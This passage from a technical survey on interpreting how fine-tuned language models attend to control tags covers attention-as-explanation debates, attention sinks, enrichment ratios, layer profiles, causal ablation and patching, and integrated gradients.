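Researchers debated whether attention weights explain predictions before they used the weights to study control tags. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of which words matter, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested classifiers and question-answering models in which a recurrent network reads the text in both directions and a single attention layer averages the resulting vectors.

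Attention weights did not reliably match other measures of a word's importance, and changing them did not reliably change the prediction. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and gradients was about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation between attention weights and the effect of deleting each word was about 0.30. On posts about baseball and hockey, the correlation with gradients was about 0.1. For one negative film review, the model gave most weight to the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found alternative weights that concentrated on "was" and left the predicted probability of a positive review at 0.01. Shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of 0.006.

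This may be because a recurrent network passes information along the sentence before the attention layer, which can make the vectors at different words much alike. The difference u − r in the mixing identity is then small whatever the weights. Consistent with this, when Jain and Wallace used a network that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65.

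Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but objected to their alternative attention weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace searched for new weights separately for each text, independently of those parameters, which gave them great freedom, especially when the output is a single number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation", so the existence of another set of weights does not make the original ones meaningless.

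In one of their own tests, Wiegreffe and Pinter fixed all attention weights to be equal and retrained the models. On news articles the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the learned weights were hardly needed there and the dataset could not settle the question. On hospital records of possible diabetes patients it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary between runs. The weights were quite stable on short film-review sentences, but on the diabetes records they varied a lot for patients without the diagnosis.

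Next, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the original model's weights to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. For diabetes, this network scored 0.753 with those weights, 0.699 when it learned its own and 0.404 with equal weights, so the original weights carried information about which words matter. Finally, they trained full models to reproduce the original predictions while using attention weights as different as possible from the original's. One such model matched the original's F1 of 0.775 on diabetes with clearly different weights. But when they gave the simpler network weights from a more extreme model of this kind, it scored only 0.503. They concluded that attention weights can be informative, but that people should hesitate to treat them as the one faithful explanation of a prediction.

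Their test with different random seeds would be useful for control tags. If models fine-tuned on the same data with different seeds put very different attention mass on a tag, but the tag's effect stays the same, the mass is weak evidence of the tag's role.

Kobayashi and colleagues studied value vectors in BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions. Using 992 passages from Wikipedia, they compared each attention weight with the length, or norm, of the weighted value vector. BERT's separator token, which marks the end of a passage, received very large weights but had short value vectors, so it contributed little to the output. The correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Words that were more common in BERT's training data tended to have shorter value vectors, but attention weight was almost unrelated to word frequency.

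A control tag that opens nearly every fine-tuning example is a very common token, so it might also receive a large attention weight but contribute little. This possibility is a reason to measure value vectors, though BERT's behaviour doesn't show that a fine-tuned decoder-only model will do the same.

The length of the weighted value vector is a better measure than the weight alone, but it still doesn't measure the effect of blocking the tag. In the two invented models above, this length is 0.80 × 1.4 = 1.12 for the model with the large mass and 0.10 × 12.0 = 1.20 for the model with the small mass. These lengths are nearly equal, but blocking the tag changes the outputs by 0.08 and 1.18 respectively. The length depends only on the tag's contribution, m·u, while the effect of blocking depends on how that contribution differs from what would replace it.

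The dispute was not settled. *Order in the Court* (2021) reports that some researchers proposed ways to make attention weights more faithful, while others questioned the need for this when methods designed to measure importance already exist. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both original positions rested mainly on experiments.

### Learning a weight for each head

Jain and Wallace's models had one set of attention weights per prediction. A transformer has hundreds, and averaging them treats every head as equally informative. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead learn how much each head should count. Their method, AT2, scores a source s, which can be a token, a sentence or a tag, by

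score(s) = Σ θₕ · mₕ(s)

The sum runs over all heads h in all layers. The term mₕ(s) is head h's attention mass on the source s, averaged over the generated tokens, and θₕ is a learned parameter for that head. Training starts with all θₕ equal, which makes the score plain average attention.

To fit these numbers, Cohen-Wang and colleagues take 2,000 examples and run the model 32 times on each, every time blocking a random subset of about half the source tokens in all layers and heads and recording the probability of the original response. They predict the effect of each ablation by adding up the scores of the remaining tokens, and adjust the θₕ so that these predictions correlate as closely as possible with the log-odds of the recorded probabilities. Fitting takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but scoring a new text then needs no further ablations.

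Two tests measure the quality of the scores. The first removes the five highest-scoring sources and measures the fall in the log-probability of the response, which should be large. The second removes random sets of sources and computes the rank correlation between the predicted and actual probabilities. On both tests, AT2 consistently did better than plain average attention and a simple gradient measure, and about as well as methods that run dozens of ablations for every new text. Plain averaging was particularly poor for Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, but AT2 worked well on it, so the attention weights contained usable information that averaging had obscured.

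Cheng and colleagues tested more recent models, again using passages marked by human annotators. They compared AT2 with a plain sum over heads, measuring both at the last position. Across eight models, the top-ranked passage was correct 16% to 65% of the time with the plain sum and 42% to 76% with AT2, compared with 10% for a random choice. AT2 did better on every model. For the Gemma models, AT2 had to be restricted to the layers that can attend to the entire text, which raised its score on Gemma-4-31B from 27.7% with all heads to 41.5%.

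θₕ stands in for the mixing identity's (u − r)·g, the part of a head's effect that mass leaves out. But θₕ is one fixed number per head, while the true quantity changes with the text, the tag and the predicted word. If FORMAL and CASUAL receive the same mass in every head, AT2 gives them the same score, even if they have opposite effects on the next word. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out the related limitation that the tokens a model attends to affect its whole set of predictions, not just the word it generates. For example, a head's attention to the tag may affect the probabilities of both "Please" and "Just", but its mass on the tag is the same whichever word follows. AT2 also leaves out interactions between tokens, such as when a tag matters only if there is no formal greeting.

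The learned weights also cannot do much about the indirect route. The ablations used to fit them include this route, because they block a token at every position, but the score uses attention mass only from the positions that produce the response. If those positions hardly attend to a source, its score stays low unless θₕ is very large. When Tang and colleagues applied AT2 in one step to the airline and retail conversations with Llama-3.1-8B, it found 21.0% of the original sources, only slightly more than the 18.6% for plain averaging.

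## How much attention is more than expected

An attention mass of 0.12 on a two-token tag is three times the tag's even share if the model can attend to fifty tokens, but less than its even share if it can attend to only ten. Researchers therefore judge a mass by its enrichment ratio, which is the mass divided by a comparison level. Different comparison levels can give very different ratios for the same mass.

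### Uniform attention as the comparison

The simplest comparison level is uniform attention, in which a head gives every visible token the same weight. If the tag has k tokens and the position can attend to t tokens in all, uniform attention gives the tag a mass of k/t. The enrichment ratio for an observed mass m is then

E = m / (k/t)

With k = 2, t = 50 and m = 0.12, the comparison level is 0.04 and the ratio is 3. The mass can't exceed 1, so the ratio can't exceed t/k, which is 25 at position 50 but only 5 at position 10.

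The softmax formula gives the ratio a simple meaning:

E = (mean of exp(score) over the tag's tokens) / (mean of exp(score) over all visible tokens)

In the earlier example, the exponentials were 7.39 for FORMAL, 2.72 for the colon and 1 for each of the eight other tokens. The mean is 5.05 over the tag's two tokens and 1.81 over all ten, so the ratio is 2.8. With a hundred other tokens instead of eight, the mass falls from 0.56 to 0.09, but the ratio rises to 4.7 because the tag's exponentials make up less of the overall mean. Dividing the tag's average weight by the average weight of only the other tokens gives 5.05 in both cases.

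Averaging over positions before dividing by the comparison level can give a very different result from averaging afterwards. Suppose a one-token tag has a mass of 0.10 at the tenth position and 0.05 at the hundredth. The ratios are 1 and 5, and their mean is 3. But dividing the mean mass, 0.075, by the mean comparison level, 0.055, gives about 1.4, because this method weights the tenth position's ratio ten times as heavily as the hundredth's. For a tag that should steer a long text, separate ratios for early and late positions are more informative than either average. Averaging over heads at a single position doesn't cause this problem, since every head has the same comparison level there.

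*Transformers as Measure-Theoretic Associative Memory* (Kawata and Suzuki, 2026) compares attention with the uniform level in a small artificial task. Each input had 5,000 tokens, each with a number and one of two labels, followed by a query token with one of those labels. The model had to compute a quantity that depended only on the tokens whose label matched the query's. These labels are not control tags, but attention to them can be judged in the same way. Uniform attention gives each token a weight of 1/5,000, or 0.0002. After training, two of the model's four heads gave the matching tokens an average weight of 0.0004, twice the uniform level, and the other tokens practically nothing. About half of the tokens matched, so this was the highest average possible. A third head did the reverse, and the fourth was close to uniform. Averaged over all four heads, the weight on matching tokens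 was 0.000249, only 1.2 times the uniform level, because the average hides that three heads each gave almost all of their attention to one label.

Kawata and Suzuki also checked the attention reading by shuffling the query tokens among the examples, leaving everything else in place. The mean squared error rose from 0.0144 to 0.775, so the model clearly depends on the query. But the query's label also determines the sign of the correct answer, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from attending to the wrong tokens.

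Uniform attention is a reasonable baseline in this task because the two kinds of token are mixed at random, so neither has a positional advantage. A control tag, by contrast, always comes at the start.

### Attention sinks

Many heads direct much of their attention to the start of the input, whatever tokens are there. A token that draws attention regardless of its meaning is called an attention sink. The sink is usually the first token, but it can be a later one with little meaning of its own.

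Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, ran LLaMA-3.2-1B on ten ordinary sentences. In the third layer, the attention weight on the first token averaged 0.89 over all heads and positions. In a ten-token sentence, uniform attention would give the first token 0.29, the average of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10.

A strong sink can make a tag's enrichment ratio almost meaningless. If the start token's score in the running example rises from 0 to 6 and the other scores stay the same, the start token gets a weight of 0.96. The tag's mass falls from 0.56 to 0.02 and its ratio from 2.8 to 0.12, although the head still scores the tag higher than every word of the message by the same margin as before.

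The error goes the other way if the tag itself is the sink. In a format without a start token, FORMAL would be the first token, and it could draw most of the attention even if the model had learned nothing about register. Mao and colleagues' results suggest that the first token's meaning hardly matters. When they gave the model sequences of five random tokens with no start token, the first token still developed the extreme internal values that usually accompany a sink.

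The softmax is one cause of sinks, because it makes a head's attention weights add up to 1 even where the head has nothing useful to contribute. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) analyses a task in which a model must output the average of the past tokens at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. It proves that a single-layer model can bring its error close to zero only if it puts nearly all its attention on a fixed sink token at every non-trigger position. In a model with several layers, at least one layer must have a sink at some non-trigger position. In the experiments, ReLU attention, which lacks the softmax's normalization, solved the task just as accurately without a sink.

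A sink can cancel a head's output only if its value vector is very short. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove a bound on that length. Suppose the sink gets a weight of at least 1 − ε, no value vector is longer than V, and the head's output is no longer than δ. Then the length of the sink's value vector is at most

(δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

With a weight of 0.95, V = 1 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.063, so the sink contributes almost nothing even though it receives almost all of the head's attention.

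A second line of research examines why one token attracts so much attention. Researchers usually attribute this to massive activations, a few entries in the token's vector that become extremely large in an early layer. Mao and colleagues traced them to one of the 2,048 entries in the input to the second layer's feedforward network. For the first token, this entry averaged 8.8. When they set it to −7.5 or less, the massive activations disappeared and the first token's average weight in the next layer fell from 0.89 to about 0.46. Even after this collapse, the first token probably still received more than an even share. The weight stayed near 0.89 for every setting from −2.5 upwards, including zero, so the sink doesn't require this entry to be large and positive.

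### Where the attention goes in a web address

*Beyond URLs* has the clearest case of a sink inside a tag. Fan and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on web pages preceded by different kinds of information. For one model, they put each page's full web address between two marker tokens. An address has three parts: a prefix ("https" and the punctuation after it), the site's domain name, and a suffix that identifies the page. The prefix carries no information about the page's content.

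Fan and colleagues ran the model on 100 pages with their addresses and averaged the attention weights over the heads of each layer. A large part of the attention on the address went to the prefix, and the domain and suffix received relatively little. If attention showed which part mattered, training with the prefix alone should have given most of the benefit of the full address. They tested this by training further models with only one part each:

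| Part of the address in training | Average score on nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Full address | 47.7 |
| Domain only | 47.2 |
| Suffix only | 46.9 |
| Prefix only | 46.6 |
| No address | 46.7 |

The prefix gave no benefit. The domain gave about half of the full address's gain, and the suffix gave a little. But with the suffix, the training loss fell almost as fast as with the full address. Fan and colleagues attribute this to copying, since the suffix is often a short summary of the page and contains words that soon appear in the text.

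Enrichment ratios against uniform attention would not have prevented the misreading. The prefix is only a few tokens long and the suffix is usually longer, so dividing by k/t would make the prefix stand out even more. The prefix also could not have been storing information about the rest of the address, because it comes first and the causal mask prevents it from attending to the domain and suffix.

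The researchers, however, measured attention with the address present but ran the benchmarks with nothing between the two markers. The benchmark scores therefore show which part of the address helped the model learn, not which part changes its predictions when a user supplies an address. The training loss result is closer to measuring the effect of a tag, because the suffix was present. A more direct test would swap the domain or the suffix in front of the same 100 pages and measure the change in log-probability.

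The colon in the tag "FORMAL:" is the same for every tag, like the prefix, but it comes after the word that varies, so it can attend to FORMAL and pass the register on. Separate masses for the word and the colon are still useful, but a large mass on the colon could reflect either the register or something all the tags share, whereas a large mass on the prefix could reflect only the latter.

For another model, Fan and colleagues put the same five new tokens in front of every page, so the tokens carried no information about the page. They then gave the model artificial documents of low, medium and high quality. In the last layer, the fourth token received clearly less attention from high-quality documents, and attention patterns differed more between quality levels than within them. Attention patterns did not separate in this way by topic or format. The attention on a tag can therefore vary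 with the text that follows even if the tag never changes, so researchers should compare tags on the same message.

### Sinks that carry information

The model can use some of the attention that goes to a sink. In *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) argue that a sink can mark the tokens that attend to it. Each of those tokens receives the sink's value vector, and later layers can use this shared addition to treat the tokens as a group. Zhang et al. call this mechanism "catch, tag, and release", where "tag" refers to the mark on the tokens, not a control tag.

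The proof that this can work uses a two-layer model that averages the numbers after a separator token and ignores those before it. In the first layer, the numbers after the separator give it nearly all their attention, which marks each of them with a very large entry in its vector. The numbers before the separator cannot attend to it, so they stay unmarked. In the second layer, the last position spreads its attention evenly over the marked numbers, and the output is their average. The separator has no number of its own and receives almost no attention in the second layer, but the model relies on it completely. The proof shows that this model solves the task, but training might produce a different solution.

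A control tag could work the same way, by marking every later token as part of a formal message. Evidence from a real model, Phi-3 Medium, is suggestive. In one head in layer 3, tokens formed two groups according to which of two sinks they attended to, and a similar grouping was still visible in layer 17. Zhang and colleagues also compressed the model by half with three methods, one of which is designed to preserve the part of the weight matrices that they link to sinks. The other two methods lost some of the sinks. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, the three compressed models did about equally well without solved examples in the prompt, but the one that kept its sinks improved more when examples were added. The methods also differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that the sinks caused the larger improvement.

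Zhang and colleagues limit their account to sinks that appear later in the text and depend on the input. They accept that the sink at the first token may turn heads off, or supply a constant that the attention layer otherwise lacks. A control tag right after the start token could be either kind of sink.

Fesser and colleagues offer a way to tell the two apart, based on vision transformers, which process patches of an image much as language models process tokens. Some sinks, mostly in early and middle layers, had value vectors less than a fifth of the ordinary length. Others, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of ordinary length and added nearly the same vector at every position. Setting a sink's value vector to zero made little difference if the vector was short, but otherwise changed the model's internal representations. Researchers would first need to confirm that both patterns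 occur in language models. The same measurements could then help show whether a tag is an idle sink or passes something on, but not whether FORMAL and CASUAL pass on different things.

### Attention to XML tags

Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, report attention to tags without a uniform level or the start token's share. They prompted language models to repeat a question with XML tags around its key facts, and then to answer it with tags around the matching facts. These tags mark pieces of a text and do not name a property it should have, so they are not control tags. The attention figures are for the final layer:

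| Tokens | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|
| XML tags | 5.61% | 3.45% |
| Facts inside the tags | 2.79% | 1.85% |
| The same facts in responses without tags | 3.34% | 2.26% |

The tags received about twice as much attention as the facts inside them, but it is unclear whether these figures are averages per token or totals. Nguyen and colleagues give a formula that averages over the tokens in each group, but they describe the results as percentages of total attention and add the figures for tags and facts together. If the figures are averages, a tag token received about twice the attention of a fact token on average, but if they are totals, the tags may be ahead only because they contain more tokens.

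The formula also sums the attention from all positions, which favours early tokens because more positions can attend to them. In a 500-token text with uniform attention, the tenth token would receive a total weight of about 4.0 and the 250th about 0.7. This hardly affects the comparison between tags and the facts inside them, since they are next to each other. It matters more for the comparison with untagged responses, which do not repeat the question. The facts may receive less attention in the tagged responses partly because those responses are longer.

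Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the tags attract attention because their vectors contain information about the facts they enclose. A closing tag can attend to the fact before it, but an opening tag comes before its fact, so it could hold information about that fact only if the prompt contained an earlier copy. Separate attention figures for opening and closing tags would help test this explanation.

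They also tested the tags directly by moving them to random phrases in the answers to the worked examples at the start of the prompt. Accuracy fell by 2.13 points on average but remained 1.21 points above that of ordinary prompts without tags. Some of the remaining gain may come from repeating the question, which improved accuracy by itself in another of their experiments. Measuring attention to the misplaced tags would show whether tags draw attention only when they mark the right facts.

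### Better comparison levels

Suppose a head has a mass of 0.12 on "FORMAL:" at the fiftieth position and a weight of 0.80 on the start token. The table compares this mass with five levels. The masses used for the comparison levels in the last three rows are invented.

| Comparison | Mass on the tag | Comparison level | Enrichment ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform attention | 0.12 | 0.040 | 3.0 |
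| Uniform attention without the start token | 0.60 | 0.041 | 14.7 |
| The untuned model on the same input | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1.2 |
| "NOTE:" in place of "FORMAL:" | 0.12 | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| "CASUAL:" in place of "FORMAL:" | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1.0 |

Uniform attention controls only for the lengths of the tag and the text. Leaving out the start token and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1 also controls for the strength of the start token's sink. The other weights add up to 0.20, so the tag's rescaled mass is 0.12/0.20 = 0.60, and its uniform level is 2/49. In the earlier example, where a start token with a score of 6 lowered the ratio to 0.12, this correction brings it back up to 2.7. But the rescaled mass only shows how the head divides the attention that doesn't go to the start token. If the start token's value vector is close to zero, the head's output may be small even though the tag accounts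 for most of it. The correction also doesn't remove the effect of a sink inside the tag, such as the prefix of a web address.

Running the untuned model on the same input controls for position, for sinks that the model already had, and for attention that the word "FORMAL" would attract through its ordinary meaning. Any increase over this baseline is due to fine-tuning, though not necessarily to the tags, so a model fine-tuned on the same messages without tags is a useful second comparison. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned small models on responses with XML tags and, separately, on responses without them, and measured the entropy of the attention weights, which is lower when attention is more concentrated. For Llama-3.2-1B, the entropy was 1.671 before fine-tuning, 1.524 after training with tags and 1.847 after training without them. Training with tags therefore gave an entropy 0.147 lower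 than the untuned model's and 0.323 lower than that of the model trained without tags. Neither comparison works well if the tag is a new token that the comparison model has never seen, because its embedding is then untrained.

Replacing the tag with a neutral or random word controls for position and length within the fine-tuned model. If any word in that position becomes an attention sink, the replacement will too, and the ratio of the tag's attention mass to the replacement's will stay near 1. A word's novelty can also affect its attention mass, so averaging over many replacements is safer than using one.

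The wrong tag is the strictest comparison, because the model has seen both tags equally often in the same place. If the same message follows each tag, a difference in attention mass must come from the tag's identity or from how well it fits the message. The wrong tag can also receive more mass, for instance if a head responds to a conflict between the tag and the greeting. Even if the ratio of the two masses is 1, the tags may have different value vectors.

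## Attention to the tag from layer to layer

A layer profile lists the attention mass on the tag in each layer of a model. To make one, a researcher chooses the positions at which to read attention, adds up each head's weights on the tag, averages over many test inputs and combines the heads of each layer into one number. For CTRL, this would reduce 768 heads to 48 numbers. The profile shows the depth at which attention to the tag is strongest, but that depth may not show what the model does with the tag.

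The layer where attention to the tag peaks can depend on how the heads are combined. Suppose each layer has 16 heads. In one layer, a single head has a mass of 0.90 on the tag and the other fifteen have 0.02 each, while in another layer all sixteen have 0.15. The second layer has the higher mean (0.15 versus 0.075), but the first has the higher maximum (0.90 versus 0.15). Attention sinks can also shape the profile, since a layer with a weak sink has more attention left for the tag.

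### What a peak might mean

A peak in the early layers could mean that the model copies the register into other tokens. A peak in the middle layers could mean that it selects a style by combining the tag with the message, and one in the last layers that it uses the tag to choose the next word. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026) describes a similar sequence from earlier research, in which early layers handle local and grammatical features, middle layers integrate the context, and later layers prepare the prediction.

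The profile alone isn't enough to distinguish these readings. Suppose attention from the full stop to FORMAL peaks in layer 20 of 48. The heads there might be selecting a style, or they might be copying the register to the full stop for layer 45 to use. They might have no effect on register if FORMAL and CASUAL have similar value vectors. The profile also wouldn't show heads copying the register into the words of the message, because those heads attend from "Your" or "parcel" rather than from the full stop.

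A model can also use information many layers after attention heads read it. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies a 32-layer model that switches from English to French after a certain phrase. It reports that attention heads gather information from the phrase into the last position in layers 3 to 7, counting from 0. The feedforward network in layer 31 makes the largest contribution to the French words, about 62% of the effect. An attention profile would show the early reading but miss this last step, because feedforward networks have no attention weights.

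In *How Do Instructions Shape Speech?*, Mathur, Sayed and colleagues (2026) report a later peak in CapSpeech, a text-to-speech model with 25 layers. They gave it captions containing style words such as "calm" or "harsh". The model uses cross-attention, in which audio positions attend to caption tokens that a separate encoder has already processed. Over 3,520 generated clips, the average attention weight on a style word was highest in layer 17, counting from 0, at 0.034.

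Mathur and colleagues consider the layers around this peak the most critical for style. But function words and punctuation peaked only one layer later, at 0.108, so the peak may partly reflect how those layers attend to captions in general. The profile also doesn't show that the weight on style words fell from 0.053 to 0.010 between the first and last of the 24 steps in which CapSpeech generates each clip. Mathur and colleagues leave interventions on attention, and comparisons with baseline attention patterns, to future work. The layer number wouldn't carry over to a control tag, because CapSpeech's cross-attention divides its weight among caption tokens only, while a decoder-only model that attends to a tag also attends to the message.

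### Blocking and patching one layer at a time

*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* combines a layer profile with two interventions in a transformer with only four layers. The researchers trained it on artificial descriptions of people, such as "This person is named Bob, lives in Paris, speaks French". Five rules linked the details, such as that anyone named Alice had to be a builder. In that rule, the name is a condition token, which determines what a later word should be. Unlike a control tag, it is part of the sentence and fixes one particular word.

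On average, 40% of the pretraining sentences broke a rule. For half of the models this share stayed constant (the balanced curriculum), and for the other half it rose from 5% to 80% (the imbalanced curriculum). The researchers then fine-tuned all the models, 20 per curriculum, on sentences that broke no rules, and tested them on prompts such as "This person is named Alice and works as a". At the last token of each prompt, the model has to predict the detail that the rule fixes.

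At that last token, attention to the condition token was strongest in the early layers under both curricula. First-layer attention was clearly higher after the imbalanced curriculum. The peak also appeared earlier in pretraining under that curriculum and stayed high through fine-tuning, so fine-tuning did not create it.

To find out whether the models depended on this attention, the researchers blocked it in one layer at a time. In every head of the chosen layer, they set the weight from the last token to the condition token to zero and rescaled the other weights. In the running example, blocking the tag's two tokens would raise the weight on each of the other eight from 0.055 to 0.125. The researchers then ran the rest of the model and recorded the probability of a completion that breaks the rule.

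Blocking the early layers made rule-breaking more likely, and the effect shrank with depth. The first-layer effect was much larger after the imbalanced curriculum, which matches the profile. Ungrammatical completions stayed close to zero, so the blocking had not simply damaged the model. But a small effect in a later layer doesn't prove that the layer never reads the condition token, since the last token may already have received the information in an earlier layer.

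Activation patching tests the reverse, whether one layer's output is enough to produce the behaviour:

1. The researchers ran the model on a source prompt that triggers a rule, and stored the output of one layer's attention block at the last token.
2. They ran it on a destination prompt that was identical except for a name that triggers no rule.
3. In the same layer and position of this second run, they replaced the attention block's output with the stored one.
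4. They let the later layers continue and measured the probability of the word that the source prompt's rule requires, such as "builder".

Patching the early layers raised this probability substantially, and patching later layers raised it less. Patching the first layer again had a larger effect after the imbalanced curriculum. In the first layer, the two runs have identical inputs at every position except the name, so the name accounts for the whole difference between the stored output and the one it replaces. In later layers, the representations of other tokens may already contain information about the name, in which case the patch also includes the name's indirect effect through those tokens.

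Another experiment in the study shows that a layer can be sufficient for a behavior without being necessary for it. Two-layer models had to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, depending on solved examples in the prompt. In the models trained on an imbalanced mixture of the two tasks, the researchers replaced the output of the second attention block with its average. The models still copied the last symbol with 99.1% accuracy, so they didn't need that block for the task. Yet when the prompt contained examples of the wrong rule, replacing the block's keys and values with those from a run with the right examples fully restored accuracy. Similarly, patching one layer might make a message formal even if the model normally gets the register from another layer.

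The result of patching also depends on the input that the patched run starts from. When Kulumba and colleagues replaced the trigger phrase with random noise, restoring the last position's original values at layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect. The same patch recovered 47% when they replaced the phrase with common English words instead. They attribute the difference to the noise, which disrupted the heads in later layers. Replacing a control tag with the other tag avoids such noise.

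### A profile older than the fine-tuning

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) compares layer profiles before and after fine-tuning in Laya, a 28-layer model that reads text in both directions and does not generate any. Given a text, a question and several answer options, Laya scores each option. An option has a name, such as "billing", and a description, with a marker token in front. The model reads the option's score from this marker. The names are not control tags, but a marker's attention to its own option's name can be measured in the same way as attention to a tag.

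To see whether Laya follows names or descriptions, Khan and colleagues moved every name to another option's description. The published model then chose the option with the correct name on 52.7% of 951 questions. A version that they fine-tuned on ordinary examples did so on 58.8%, and a version whose fine-tuning data included names moved to the wrong descriptions did so on 10.9%.

In the model fine-tuned on ordinary examples, markers attended most to their own names in layers 5, 6, 13, 16, 17 and 20, counting from 0. The attention mass on those names averaged 12.3% in these layers and 3.5% in the others. The released checkpoint ranked the layers in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The fine-tuned model had therefore inherited nearly the whole pattern, which examining that model alone would not have shown.

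The same profile also had a correlation of 0.96 with the profile of the version trained on moved names, which rarely followed the names. A blocking experiment explains why the behaviour differed so much when the profiles were so similar. On a sample of 320 questions, the version trained on moved names followed the name 11.2% of the time. When Khan and colleagues blocked attention from the markers to the descriptions in layers 14 to 17, the figure rose to 55.9%. The model was still processing the names, but the descriptions normally outweighed them.

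Researchers studying a control tag should therefore make the same profile for the untuned model. A high rank correlation between the two profiles doesn't rule out learning, because it compares only how the layers rank by attention mass. If fine-tuning doubled the mass in every layer, the correlation would still be 1. Subtracting the untuned model's profile from the tuned model's would show the change.

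Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models on exam questions, either with eight relevant documents before each question or with none. In each layer, they measured each head's attention mass on the documents and took the highest value. This maximum was higher in the models trained with documents, mainly in the middle layers. Both kinds of model started from the same weights, so the difference must come from fine-tuning.

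Models trained by updating only the attention modules did better with helpful documents than models trained by updating only the feedforward networks, but were more easily misled by documents supporting a wrong answer. This is good evidence that training the attention modules increases reliance on context, though it doesn't isolate the effect of the middle layers.

### Layers are a better guide than heads

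Khan and colleagues also tested which parts of Laya's profile mattered. They blocked the markers' attention to their own names in every head, across windows of four layers. In the model fine-tuned on ordinary examples, blocking this attention in layers 14 to 17 reduced the share of questions on which the model followed a moved name from 66.9% to 16.2%. With the names in their original places, accuracy fell only from 90.3% to 90.0%. Blocking the markers' attention to the question, the text or the other options had little effect.

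The early peaks in layers 5 and 6 were misleading. Blocking windows within layers 0 to 7 changed the share by at most 0.6 points, although Khan and colleagues had predicted that the model would read the names there. They also patched the markers' internal values from a run with the original names into a run with moved names, and measured how much of its lead the correct option regained. Before layer 13, this recovered less than 5% of the lost lead. At layer 16, it recovered 90% on the question types used to choose components and 70% on the others. Patching the name tokens' values instead recovered about 90% at layer 12 and 20% at layer 20. The information therefore moved from the names to the markers between layers 12 and 20.

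Across the 13 windows, attention mass on the name had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the effect of blocking it. Across the 448 heads, its correlation with the effect of removing a head was 0.01. The head with the highest mass had 74.8% of its attention on the name but was not among the 20 heads whose removal had the largest effect. Sixteen of those 20 had less than 3% of their attention on the name.

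These two correlations compare slightly different things. For windows, Khan and colleagues blocked exactly the attention they had measured, but for heads they replaced the head's entire output, at every position, with an average. A head that never attends from a marker to its name can still matter, for example by preparing information that other heads use. Blocking the attention to names in one head at a time would be a fairer test. The windows also overlap, so the 0.73 figure is based on fewer than 13 independent measurements.

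Removing heads one at a time can also make a head look less important than it is, because a backup head may compensate for the missing one (*HydraHead*, 2026). Laya had similar redundancy between layers. The largest effect of blocking a single layer was 41.2 points, while blocking layers 14 to 17 together had an effect of 50.7 points.

### Picking the best of many

In any model, some layer and some head will attend most to the tag. If the tag had no effect through any of CTRL's 768 heads, testing each head at the 5% level would still show an effect in about 38 of them by chance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) warns that ordinary confidence intervals are too optimistic for a component chosen because it looked best. A simple remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of components tested. For 768 heads, the 5% threshold becomes 0.0065%.

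Another remedy is to choose heads on one set of inputs and test them on another. *ObserverBench* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers ranked 784 heads by attention to a target, then removed each of the top 32 in turn on separate prompts. They kept eight and tested them on 256 further prompts, where removing them had a much larger effect than removing matched control heads. Testing on new prompts guards against choosing heads that seemed important only by chance, but ranking by attention first would have excluded most of the heads that mattered in Laya.

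An effect that holds on new inputs may still not be specific to one task. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) chose the five most important of 144 heads for a copying task. On new examples, removing these heads had an average effect of 0.412 nats, compared with 0.029 for randomly chosen heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws matched the chosen heads. But the effect was only 0.139 nats larger than on an unrelated arithmetic task, a difference within the range that random heads often produced, so some of the damage may have been general. For a control tag, the equivalent check is whether blocking a head also harms predictions that don't depend on register.

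*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes running the whole analysis on models with randomised weights as well. If b of B such models give a result at least as strong as the real model's, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

If none of 19 randomised models matches the trained model's result, p is 0.05. For a layer profile, that result could be the highest enrichment ratio in any layer. Because each randomised model's highest ratio is also taken across all layers, no further correction for the number of layers is needed. But a peak inherited from the untuned model could easily pass this test, since random weights contain nothing learned in pretraining. To test whether the model learned the peak from the link between tags and texts, the comparison models should start from the same pretrained weights and undergo the same fine-tuning, but with the tags shuffled among the texts.

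## Integrated gradients applied to a tag

An attention profile records which positions attend to the tag. Integrated gradients estimate how much each input token contributed to the prediction, so the tag's score covers every route through the model, including value vectors, feedforward networks and the words between the tag and the prediction. The size of that score depends on what the researcher chooses to explain and on the baseline, the input against which the actual input is compared.

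### Why a plain gradient can vanish

In a linear model, an input's contribution is its value multiplied by its coefficient. Multiplying each input by its gradient, the rate at which the output F changes with that input, extends this idea to neural networks, but fails where F no longer responds to small changes in the input.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example:

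F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

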